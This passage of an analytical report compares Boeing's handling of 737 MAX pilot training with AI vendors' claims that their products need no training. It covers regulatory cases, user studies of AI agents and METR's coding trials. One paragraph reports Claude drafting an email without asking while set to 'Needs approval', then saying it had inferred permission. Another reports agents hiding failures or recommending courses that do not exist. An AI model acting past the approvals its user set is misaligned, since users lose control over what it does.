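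The committee also found that Boeing left a synthetic airspeed indicator off the MAX partly because it might have led to a simulator requirement. The indicator estimates an aircraft's speed from other data so that the crew can spot a false reading. The committee gave cost and the production schedule as other reasons, so it is unclear how much the training goal mattered by itself.

The Level B training requirements also affected the checklists. In July 2014 Forkner proposed presenting one technique for trimming the aircraft as a basic skill that pilots would find intuitive. A colleague doubted that this was still true of younger pilots or those who relied heavily on automation, a concern that matched the loss of manual skill Bainbridge had described three decades earlier. Forkner agreed that the colleague was probably right, but said the Level B requirements limited their options. Boeing's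 staff felt unable to address the problem by asking for more training.

Foreign airlines could still give their pilots more training than the FAA required, and in June 2017 one was considering simulator sessions. Forkner told the airline that once the engines were running, the only difference between the two models' procedures was the position of a handle, and that a simulator requirement would be "quite burdensome". The airline dropped the idea. Its name is blacked out in the published emails, but on the day Forkner began writing to it, he also complained to a colleague that Lion Air might need a simulator to fly the MAX. That December he boasted that he had dissuaded another foreign airline and saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

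An airline that asks about simulator training is doing what economists expect of a sceptical buyer. Asking didn't help here because the airline had to rely on the seller for the answer.

### The test pilot who took ten seconds

Boeing had some evidence that pilots might struggle. In November 2012 one of its engineers emailed colleagues about simulator sessions in which the stabilizer moved by itself during a tightening turn. One test pilot, helped by good teamwork, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to reach the switch that cuts power to the stabilizer, and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA defines a catastrophic failure as one likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

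Boeing assumed that airline pilots would respond within four seconds, in line with FAA guidance on how quickly pilots deal with a runaway stabilizer. After the crashes, an international panel of aviation authorities looked for studies supporting the guidance and found none.

A test of two pilots cannot show how common slow reactions are. If only one pilot in 20 were this slow, a random pair would include a slow one about 10% of the time, so the result was a reason to test more pilots. The test was also easier than a real flight in some ways. The two were professional test pilots in sessions about this kind of failure, and they faced the earlier, weaker version of MCAS. A real sensor failure would also have set off several unrelated warnings at once. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, found that Boeing had not tested how these warnings together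 would affect pilots.

The engineer who reported the test asked his colleagues whether trained pilots who knew about MCAS would respond fast enough for Boeing to rate the failure "hazardous", or whether some would respond too slowly and Boeing should choose the more serious rating, "catastrophic". Boeing chose "hazardous". Its staff recorded the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and explained in them that the lower rating depended on teamwork and on training pilots to recognise a runaway stabilizer. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the result, and maintained that no rule required it to. Teal said he had learned of it only while preparing for his interview with the committee's staff.

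The rating affected the design. Each MAX has two of the sensors that MCAS depends on, but MCAS used only one on any flight. FAA guidance is that no single failure should have catastrophic results, so a "catastrophic" rating would have made relying on one sensor very hard to defend. Boeing's own assessment did not treat an MCAS failure as serious enough to require a second sensor. The aircraft's safety therefore depended partly on how well pilots could supervise MCAS, yet Boeing removed MCAS from their manual and tried to minimize their training.

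### Two crashes and a reversal

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a refurbished sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. An alert that should have appeared when the two sensors disagreed did not work, because Lion Air had not bought an optional display. Boeing employees had known that the alert didn't work on most MAX aircraft. MCAS had also activated on the aircraft's previous flight, but that crew landed safely.

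On 10 November Boeing sent airlines a message with technical details of MCAS. Exactly four months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. A faulty sensor reading had again triggered MCAS. Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months.

In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots before the aircraft returned to service. The New York Times reported that pilots in recent simulator tests had not used the right procedures in emergencies. By then, Boeing had redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly, so it was recommending more training than before, for a safer aircraft. This casts doubt on its earlier claim that two hours at a computer were enough, although after 346 deaths a manufacturer has good reason to recommend more training than pilots strictly need.

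### How far the training goal explains the crashes

Leverkuhn and Teal denied that the goal was financial. Both said they had taken no part in negotiating the Southwest contract and were largely unaware of it. They argued that making the two models alike was safer, because a pilot might fly from Houston to Kansas City in an NG and on to Detroit in a MAX, and shouldn't have to remember which one he was in. Teal called the cost of the training minor.

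The safety argument is a good reason to make the aircraft similar, but a poor reason to limit what pilots learn about the remaining differences. Staff could also be influenced by the commercial goal without knowing about the contract. Forkner listed Level B among the "Ground Rules" in a 2013 presentation about the MAX, and the employees who discussed the name MCAS wrote about cost without mentioning Southwest. Teal also told the committee's staff that he didn't recall MCAS ever being a concern for Level B, but his May 2013 email had listed a change caused by MCAS among the risks to Level B.

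MCAS's reliance on a single sensor is a bigger problem for the thesis, because more training would not have removed this fault. A version that compared two sensors might have prevented both crashes whatever the pilots knew. Boeing already had a safer version of MCAS on a refuelling tanker it built for the US Air Force. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the stick. The House Transportation Committee linked the lack of a second sensor to Boeing's optimistic assumptions about pilots. But the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds came from FAA guidance, and the documents don't show that anyone chose a single sensor to avoid simulator training.

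It is also uncertain whether a simulator course would have helped. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that pilots should have practised handling MCAS failures in a simulator. But a course designed in 2016 might not have included such failures, because the FAA's Seattle office was worried about other systems and Boeing had removed MCAS from the training material. For a course to prepare pilots for MCAS failures, Boeing would first have had to explain what MCAS could do and how it could fail.

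The Ethiopian crash happened even though airlines had already received Boeing's message about MCAS. One possible explanation is that reading about a failure does not prepare pilots to handle it, which would support simulator training. Another is that the original MCAS was too difficult to control even for pilots who knew about it. In simulator tests after the Lion Air crash, investigators found that the control column became too heavy to move if MCAS activated twice and the pilot did not respond.

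Investigators also disagreed about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed to the crash. According to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023), the Ethiopian authorities blamed MCAS, while the NTSB thought the Ethiopians had paid too little attention to crew training and emergency procedures. The Ethiopian investigators left the American comments out of their final report, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

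The NTSB had already criticised Boeing in 2019, when it found that the crews on both fatal flights and on Lion Air's earlier flight had not reacted in the way Boeing assumed. This weakens any suspicion that the agency was defending an American manufacturer. Poor crew performance could itself result from understating the training that pilots need, so it is not necessarily a rival explanation. It would count against the thesis if the crews had lacked skills that any 737 pilot should have, whatever Boeing told the airlines. In February 2019, the month before the Ethiopian crash, an FAA official took this view of the Lion Air crash, calling it a "one off" and blaming the pilots.

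The documents are strong evidence that Boeing stood to gain from keeping training short and that this incentive affected what it disclosed about MCAS. It is less clear from them how many of the 346 people who died would have lived if Boeing had been open about the training pilots needed.

By January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the crashes at $19 billion, about 48 times the committee's estimate of what it might have owed Southwest. If avoiding that payment had been Boeing's only gain, the risk would have made financial sense only if the chance of such a disaster was below about 2%. Nobody at Boeing seems to have made this calculation. Teal said he did not recall discussing Level B with senior management, because he was so confident of getting it.

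### What the courts decided

The Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records that the US government charged Boeing in January 2021 with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. Prosecutors alleged that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. On the same day, they filed an agreement to hold off prosecution if Boeing met certain conditions, and Boeing admitted responsibility for the conduct. The charge was about deceiving the regulator, so it did not settle whether Boeing had misled airlines. Prosecutors also charged Forkner with fraud, and a federal jury in Texas acquitted him in March 2022.

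In October 2022, the trial court ruled that Boeing's conspiracy had "directly and proximately harmed" relatives of people who died in the crashes. This is the closest a court has come to a finding on cause. The court was deciding whether the relatives counted as crime victims with a right to be consulted, and Boeing had not been tried.

In May 2024 the Department of Justice decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing and the department negotiated a guilty plea, but the court rejected it that December. In May 2025 they signed a non-prosecution agreement under which Boeing would pay $1.1 billion and take remedial action. The court dismissed the charge that November.

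Some of the families appealed and lost. A three-judge Fifth Circuit panel held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (31 March 2026) that prosecutors had not violated the families' right to be consulted, and that the court had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. The court refused a rehearing in May. In their summary of the facts, the judges wrote that pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS had caused the crashes. This is close to the thesis, but the judges were not asked to decide what caused the crashes, and their account is much simpler than the NTSB's.

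LOT Polish Airlines, which sued Boeing for fraud, also lost. It argued that Boeing had hidden a critical change to the flight controls and, according to Exlitem's case summary *Corporate Fraud*, had left out pilot-training requirements. Catchpole (2026) reports that a Seattle jury found for Boeing on 22 May, after a two-week trial and three hours of deliberation. Jurors rejected the claims of both misrepresentation and concealment, according to ch-aviation's *Jury rejects LOT fraud claims against Boeing in MAX case*, but LOT had to prove them by "clear, cogent, and convincing evidence", a demanding standard in a civil case. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that Boeing was open with its customers, but it shows how hard it can be for a buyer to win damages for fraud, even after Congress has published the seller's internal messages. Subsidiaries of Norwegian Air are pursuing a similar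 claim, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*.

### How far the case applies to AI products

Airlines and companies that buy AI both save money when a product needs little training. Boeing relied on pilots to catch a rare failure in a system that otherwise worked unnoticed, and overestimated how quickly they would do so. An AI vendor makes a similar assumption when it expects a clerk to notice the one payment in a hundred that an AI agent gets wrong.

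Selling AI agents for office work differs greatly from selling the MAX, however. The FAA had to approve the MAX training before US airlines could use it, and in 2020 Congress tightened the rules for certifying aircraft. A company that sells an AI agent can usually describe the training as it likes without asking a regulator. This makes it easier to claim that no training is needed, but it also removes one of Boeing's motives for hiding information. Boeing feared that a single new function could lead regulators to require simulator training instead of a computer course, at great expense to its customers. If an AI vendor recommends an extra hour of practice, the buyer pays only for that hour.

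The Southwest contract also gave Boeing an unusually direct reason to keep training short. An AI vendor without such a clause might lose a renewal or have to give a refund if its customers turned out to need more training, but it wouldn't owe a fixed sum for every copy it had sold.

Pilots are licensed professionals who already train regularly, whereas a company can give an AI agent to an employee on their first day. But most office workers have more time than a pilot to deal with a mistake, and AI systems make mistakes often enough for users to learn from them. Lion Air's pilots had minutes to work out what MCAS was doing, and they did not know it existed. People who use an AI agent at least know it is there, although they may not know everything it has permission to do.

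The MAX is also famous because it crashed, so this one case cannot show how often promises of short training are dangerous. Other manufacturers have presumably made such promises about products that turned out to be safe, and nobody has had reason to go through their emails. Boeing's messages became public only after two crashes and a congressional investigation. Without similar access to AI companies' records, outsiders have to judge the companies' motives mainly from what they publish and what happens to their users.

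## What AI vendors say in advertisements, contracts and manuals

Regulators and an industry body have closely examined some AI companies' advertisements. The National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry, reviewed Microsoft's claims for its AI office assistant. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, took action against accessiBe, which sells software meant to make websites usable by disabled people, and Air AI, which sold AI phone agents to small businesses. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) objected to Tesla's names for its driver-assistance features.

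Regulators mostly pursue the claims that look worst, so AI companies in general probably overstate their products less than these cases suggest. But the cases can be used to compare a company's advertising with what it told customers elsewhere, and some include the company's defence.

### The four claims in sellers' own words

The statements below come from the National Advertising Division's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc*, a summary of the Air AI case by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), and the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). They match the four meanings the wholesaler's finance manager could have given to "no training".

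| Claim | Company | What it advertised |
|---|---|---|
| No setup | accessiBe | Installation that "takes just a few minutes" |
| Nothing to learn | Microsoft | "Just reference your source material in your prompt to get started" |
| No expertise | accessiBe | AI that does the 70% of accessibility work that usually involves manual effort |
| Nobody needs to watch | accessiBe | Repairs "with no human intervention" |
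| Nobody needs to watch | Air AI | A tool that could operate autonomously and replace employees |
| Nobody needs to watch | Tesla | Trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat" |

None of these statements is an outright promise that users need no training. Microsoft's sentence is mild and probably true of the skill needed to operate the product, since most office workers can mention a document in a typed request. The statements in the last three rows are much stronger because they suggest that nobody has to supervise the product.

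### Microsoft's office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and other office programs. The National Advertising Division (NAD) reviewed Microsoft's website as part of its routine monitoring and listed messages that readers might take from it, including that "Copilot can be used with little time spent learning". This is a no-training claim, but NAD made no finding on whether buyers understood the website that way or whether the claim was false.

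NAD did rule on a similar omission. Microsoft advertised that Copilot could summarise "large amounts of data", but it gave the limits, 80,000 words for summarising a document and 3,000 for rewriting one, on support pages that the advertising did not link to. By Gabaix and Laibson's test, Microsoft made the limits harder to find than necessary. NAD still accepted the claims about summarising and drafting, because Microsoft produced customer feedback and usage data showing that very few people had run into the limits.

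Usage data can show whether users have trouble with document length, because Microsoft's systems record a failed or shortened result when a file is too long. The data is much less useful for judging how well users check Copilot's output. If Copilot summarised a contract and left out the termination clause, the system would record a success, and a user who hadn't read the contract wouldn't know to complain. A vendor could therefore honestly report few complaints even when its users lacked the skill to notice mistakes.

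NAD was less satisfied with the words "seamlessly" and "in the flow of work". Microsoft used the name Copilot for both the tools inside its office programs and a chat window called Business Chat. Copilot in Word could create a Word document, but Business Chat could only write text that the user had to copy and paste. NAD thought buyers might not realise this, and recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose what Business Chat could not do. This part of the decision concerns operating skill, because the undisclosed work was a few extra steps.

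Microsoft also advertised that 67% of users said they were more productive after 6 weeks, 70% after 10 weeks and 75% after more than 10 weeks. The figures came from a survey in which 885 users gave their own impressions. NAD found that a survey of impressions could not support such a precise claim about productivity, and it recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or explain its basis. NAD did not examine five other figures, including a claim that users completed everyday tasks 29% faster, because Microsoft said it had already withdrawn them.

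The survey figures suggest that people find Copilot more useful with practice, which would count against a claim that users need no training. But each percentage describes a different group of users, so the figures could also have risen because people who found Copilot useless stopped using it.

Microsoft argued that its main audience was managers who make technology decisions, and that these buyers could question a Microsoft account manager during a sales process that typically lasted about nine months. The National Advertising Division (NAD) responded that the website also reached business buyers without technical knowledge, and that a sales process cannot correct a misleading claim that draws customers into it. The sales process also doesn't help a small firm that buys online without speaking to an account manager.

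According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025), Microsoft disagreed with some of the National Advertising Division's (NAD) conclusions but said it would follow the recommendations. NAD is a self-regulatory body, and its decision only made recommendations and imposed no fine.

### Two products that were supposed to replace people

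Microsoft's claims were mostly about convenience, but accessiBe advertised that its software, accessWidget, would do a specialist's job. After the customer added "one line of code", the AI was supposed to make the website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard for making sites usable by disabled people, within 48 hours. It would then check the site again every day. Most subscriptions cost $49 a month or $490 a year.

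The FTC alleged that accessWidget had in some cases failed to fix basic parts of a page, such as menus, headings, tables and images. The owner of a small online shop could easily miss this. If she can see the screen and use a mouse, the menu works for her, and she would have to test the site with a screen reader, the software that reads pages aloud, to find out that it doesn't work for blind visitors. She bought accessWidget because she lacked expertise in accessibility, which also made it hard for her to notice when the product failed. The failure harmed her visitors, who had never seen the advertisement.

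Buyers can't rely on outside reviews to correct their mistakes about a product if the seller paid for those reviews. According to the FTC, accessiBe paid the website Webdesigner Depot $1,900 for a review and approved it before publication. That review contains the phrase "no human intervention". The FTC also alleged that accessiBe hired a marketing company to produce many similar reviews and push criticism further down Google's search results.

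A final FTC order requires accessiBe to pay $1 million and bars it from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). The FTC approved the order on 22 April 2025, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC settles with accessiBe for misleading statements about WCAG compliance* (2025). AccessiBe settled, so no court decided whether the FTC's allegations were true.

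Air AI advertised that its "conversational AI" could replace staff. The company claimed it was better than full-time human sales agents, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's article *FTC files new AI washing case*. The FTC sued in August 2025, alleging that customers had lost as much as $250,000 each. Most of the complaint concerned promises of large earnings and refunds, so it is only partly about AI and hardly about user training.

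Air AI typically promised full refunds to customers who didn't earn two or three times their investment within a set number of months. Grossman's argument about warranties implies that this promise should have reassured buyers. But a guarantee is evidence of quality only if buyers can enforce it, and according to the FTC, Air AI rarely paid the refunds.

Air AI and its operators accepted a ban on marketing business opportunities in an FTC settlement that National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026) dates to 24 March 2026. The proposed order, which needs a judge's signature to take effect, includes an $18 million judgment. The FTC agreed to suspend most of it because the defendants could not pay, leaving them to pay $50,000, or about 0.3%. A large judgment therefore does little to deter a company that expects to run out of money.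 If $18 million is roughly what customers lost, the payment is far below the 9.4% of losses that the vendor in the earlier worked example would have to bear before honesty became more profitable than silence.

### Tesla's names for driver assistance

Tesla sold features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Both could steer and control speed, but a driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over. From May 2021 Tesla stated, mainly on its website, that the system was designed for trips in which the person in the driver's seat did nothing. The California DMV filed accusations against the company in November 2023, and Tesla later renamed the second feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

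In December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative law judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. The DMV reduced the penalty and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using the name. Tesla did so, and the DMV announced in February 2026 that it would not suspend the licences.

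Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge as finding that Tesla's naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The name is ambiguous because an aircraft's autopilot also needs a pilot to supervise it. Someone who knows aviation might therefore take the name as a warning to stay alert, but many drivers don't know how an aircraft's autopilot works.

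Tesla sued to overturn the ruling, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. Tesla mainly argued, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026), that nobody could buy a car with these features, or use them, without seeing repeated statements that they did not make the car autonomous. Tesla also complained that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses and had relied almost entirely on one law professor.

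The second point is a good one, because the best evidence that a name misleads drivers would come from drivers, including experiments in which researchers vary the name. The first point is weaker than it sounds. Even if every owner saw the warnings, buyers encounter the name in conversations, news stories and advertisements long before they reach the order page, and a buyer who already believes the car drives itself may take the warnings for legal boilerplate. Still, a driver who has clicked through several warnings can't easily claim that Tesla hid the need for supervision.

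On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue Tesla over its self-driving claims in a class action, in which many people with similar complaints sue as one, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court did so because there was no proof that all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware. The ruling did not settle whether the statement was false. But customers may find it harder to sue as a group when a company spreads its claims over many pages, posts and sales conversations than when it prints a single promise on the box.

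### What newcomers make of AI agents

The legal cases concern what companies promised, while Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, also looked at what happened when people tried the products. They first collected 102 products marketed as AI agents, using directories, a Google list of customer examples and web searches. They left out tools for programmers and other specialists to focus on what companies offer ordinary users.

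Two of the researchers then sorted the products by what their makers claimed they could do, counting a product more than once if it had several uses. Companies marketed 98 of the 102 products for finding information, 44 for recommendations, 36 for automation and 25 for writing. They marketed only 18 for operating other software directly or carrying out commands. The collection includes Netflix's recommendations, so companies and directories evidently use the word "agent" loosely. Shome and colleagues did not record what the makers wrote about training, so their survey can't show how often companies claim that a product needs none.

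The second part of the study involved 31 people who had never used an AI agent, though most of them used chatbots often. Each joined an hour-long video call and tried two of three tasks, with 20 minutes for each. The tasks were to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a ten-minute talk, and find the best use of $2,000 for personal or professional development. Participants used Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, or Manus, a similar agent that shows more of its work. The interviewer explained the task but generally refused to answer questions about the agent.

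This is close to a direct test of the claim that there is nothing to learn. Participants generally completed both tasks with reasonable success and rated the agents highly on a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100. Average ratings ranged from 69.8 for Operator to 90.6 for Manus, both on the slides task. One participant, who had expected to supply source material for the slides, was surprised that the agent did all the research, and thought it would otherwise have taken weeks.

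Shome and colleagues nevertheless found five barriers to using the agents well:

1. People misunderstood what the agent could do and what it needed from them. Some typed only the first step of a task, planning to add the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. When Operator asked one person to take over and sign in to Google Slides, the participant thought it was handing back the work of making the slides.
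2. The agents required trust before people were ready to give it. Several participants did not want to share passwords, and one disliked that the agent had chosen a hotel without asking how many beds to book.
3. The agents did not adapt to different ways of working. Some people wanted a say in every slide, others only wanted the finished set, and several asked for a way to pause or stop the agent. When the output was poor, some thought it would be quicker to start again than to get the agent to correct it.
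4. Communication took a lot of effort. The agents' progress reports buried important steps in detail, and people found it hard to put all their preferences into words. A choice of flight might depend on the price, the time of day, the number of stops and a frequent-flyer account.
5. The agents were poor at recognising their own failures. Operator kept trying to use slide-making websites that it could not control, and Manus recommended courses that did not exist.

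The fifth barrier is the most important for safety. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. When this happened, Operator usually froze without an error message. Users had learned to operate it in minutes, but many didn't realise that anything had gone wrong, and others blamed their computer's settings or assumed that they had made a mistake.

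Training could have helped these users, but so could a message saying that the website had blocked the agent. The study can't show which would have worked better because no group received training. It also had no group that did the tasks by hand or with an ordinary chatbot.

Shome and colleagues chose simple tasks that they knew the agents could do, which probably made the agents look better than they would in a real job. The products were from 2025, and OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT, so some of the failures may have disappeared. The researchers expect better models and more experienced users to reduce some of the problems, but think people will still need ways to oversee an agent, interrupt it and recover from its errors.

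The paper describes the barriers as failures to meet the expectations that marketing creates. That link is plausible, but the researchers did not vary what participants read about the agents beforehand, so someone who had never seen an advertisement for Operator might have made the same mistakes.

### Who approves what an agent does

A product's design also shows users whether the vendor expects them to supervise it. If an agent stops to ask "May I send this email?", users can tell that somebody is expected to check. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared the permission systems in 21 research proposals with those in five commercial products: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's Codex, ChatGPT and ChatGPT agent mode. They tested the commercial products in May and June 2026 by setting permissions and watching what the agents did.

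Four of the five relied at least partly on asking the user to approve actions, compared with only three of the 21 research proposals. Most of the other proposals tried to reduce the user's work, for example by letting users write rules in plain English or by predicting which permissions a task would need. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by its permissions, and the researchers found no way to turn this off or to approve actions in advance.

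This is evidence against the idea that large vendors present their agents as needing no supervision. It also means these products' safety depends on how carefully people read the requests. Suppose an office worker approves 40 requests a day, or 8,800 in a year of 220 working days, and one in 1,000 would do harm. She has to catch about nine harmful requests a year, or one every five working weeks, among thousands that look much the same. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research showing that people who receive too many requests tend to grant more permissions than they should.

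The alternatives were less demanding but harder to understand. In agent mode, ChatGPT used a browser on a remote computer, and the researchers could not set any permissions for it. It opened Gmail freely, although it needed permission in its ordinary mode. Codex had a setting, off by default, in which a second AI reviewed actions in place of the user. Once switched on, the setting applied to every tool in the session.

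Claude's settings were the most confusing. A user could set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude once created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool completely. Someone who relied on the label would believe she was approving actions that Claude took without asking her. Creating a draft is fairly harmless, though, and a person who asks for one has arguably approved it already.

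Claude Cowork works with files on the user's computer. The researchers found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it in a session. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it if the user returned to them. A user who understood this could start a new session, but she would not learn it from typing requests in plain English.

These results cover two companies' products over a few weeks, and the researchers could not see how the systems worked internally. Both companies have since released newer models, and updates can change permission settings.

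### Warnings, contracts and courses

AI companies also often advise customers not to rely too much on their products. Since at least late 2024, OpenAI has told users in its terms of use to check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. In 2025, Anthropic launched a free course, AI Fluency, which teaches "discernment", the skill of judging what an AI produces, and other skills, such as deciding what to delegate. OpenAI announced the same year that it aimed to certify 10 million Americans in using AI by 2030. Vendors also send engineers to help large customers use their systems.

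Vendors' certificate programmes are strong evidence against a simple version of the thesis, in which vendors deny that training is useful, because a company that wanted to convince the public that AI takes no skill would be unlikely to offer them. They fit better with a version in which companies promise ease to people who are deciding whether to buy and offer instruction to those who have already bought. The manager who signs the contract may see only the advertisement, and the clerk who uses the agent may see neither the advertisement nor the course.

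Courses can also raise a vendor's income from usage, though teaching customers to judge output probably raises it less than teaching them to write prompts. Because Anthropic's course covers discernment, or judging output, it is better evidence of concern about supervision than a course that teaches only prompting. Requiring customers to complete such a course before giving an agent access to their accounts would be stronger evidence, but it would slow sales.

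Terms of use are weaker evidence of openness, because they also protect the vendor. If a customer has agreed to check every output, the vendor can argue that any undetected mistake is the customer's fault. In the insurer example, a clause like this would lower the vendor's share of the losses and make silence more profitable. The clause is still correct advice, and a purchasing manager who takes it seriously will add the cost of checking to the subscription price.

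A warning is most useful when it appears as the user is making a decision. Microsoft's support pages listed the correct word limits, but users had to find them. A permission request appears when the user is about to let the agent act, but it doesn't include what to look for. The wholesaler's temp could have read every warning the vendor published and still approved the fraudulent payment.

### What advertising can reveal about motive

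An advertisement that doesn't mention training is weak evidence that the seller is hiding something, because advertisements leave out most facts about a product. Suppose half of all AI vendors know that their users need more training than buyers expect and want to conceal this, and 95% of them leave training out of their advertising. Of the other half, 80% also leave it out, because they have only a few sentences and would rather write about speed. A buyer who sees an advertisement that doesn't mention training should raise her estimate of the probability that the vendor is concealing something from 50% to only 54%.

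A false claim may be an honest mistake. The people who write advertisements usually don't test the product, and they may have seen only demonstrations that went well. A claim can also become false, or true, when the model changes. It is also unclear why Microsoft withdrew its productivity figures. The company described the withdrawal as ordinary business, but it happened while NAD was asking for evidence.

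According to the FTC's complaint, employees or others warned accessiBe in several cases that hiding its payments to reviewers was deceptive, and in some cases the company or its agents asked for the word "sponsored" to be left out. If this is true, it is hard to explain as carelessness. But this evidence concerns paid reviews and doesn't show that accessiBe knew how much expertise its customers needed to check the product.

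Tesla kept the name "Autopilot" for two years after the California DMV filed its accusations, and stopped using it in the state only to avoid a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars there. It is now suing for the right to use the name again, so it evidently thinks the name is worth a long legal fight. That may be because the name makes the car sound as if it needs less attention than it does, or because Tesla has spent years making the brand famous. Tesla's advertising alone can't show which.

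## Controlled trials of programmers using AI assistants

Advertisements can't show how well people use a product after they buy it. Researchers have measured this most thoroughly for programmers who use coding assistants, AI systems that write or change code. Programmers already divide their work into small tasks, so a researcher can randomly choose which tasks they may do with AI. With enough tasks, the two sets will be about equally hard, so any difference in the results is probably due to the AI. Code is also easier to judge than slides or a holiday plan, because a computer can run it and a reviewer can check it for known faults.

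### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

The best-known trial comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and versions of Claude that Anthropic has since replaced several times.

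The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. AI actually increased their working time by 19%. Economists and machine-learning experts who read a description of the trial were even less accurate, predicting savings of 39% and 38%.

These figures describe the tools of early 2025, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The setting was also hard for AI, because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and the developers knew them well. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers most on the kinds of task they knew best. In an earlier trial, AI made programmers 56% faster at building a very basic web server.

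The developers were also unusually good at supervising the AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code, and all of them said they had to change some of it. In the analysed screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time on tasks where AI was allowed checking and cleaning up its output. A less experienced programmer might have worked faster by accepting more of the suggestions.

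### What users can testify to

METR's trial suggests that users can be wrong even about whether a tool saves or wastes time. A vendor could still have collected sincere, enthusiastic testimonials from the trial's 16 participants. The National Advertising Division had already decided that a survey of users' impressions couldn't support Microsoft's productivity claim.

The developers logged how long they spent on each task, and screen recordings gave almost the same slowdown as their logs. Their forecasts also distinguished long tasks from short ones fairly well. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so the developers, like a vendor's customers, had to imagine how long each task would have taken the other way.

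It is even harder for a user to know that a tool requires no learning, because she would have to compare her results with those she would have had after training. Her testimonial is better evidence that the tool is pleasant or easy to operate. One developer in the trial said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study ended, so they may have valued it for something other than speed.

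The trial provides little evidence that lack of practice caused the slowdown. Although 93% of the developers had used AI language models before, only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave the developers basic live training in operating Cursor and checked that they could get it to edit files, accept its changes and undo them. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as the others, and results did not clearly improve over the first 50 hours of use.

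A vendor could cite this as a sign that there is little to learn. But the only developer with more than 50 hours of experience worked faster with AI, so the most useful skills may take longer to acquire. Becker and colleagues note that heavy users may instead get worse at working without AI, which would make it look more helpful than it is. One developer's results can't show which explanation is correct.

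### The follow-up that METR does not trust

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but soon had trouble finding people willing to work without AI, as Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). The trial collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
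|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| 10 who returned for the second | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 newcomers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

A confidence interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so these results alone are compatible with AI making no difference.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefits of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, which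 made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

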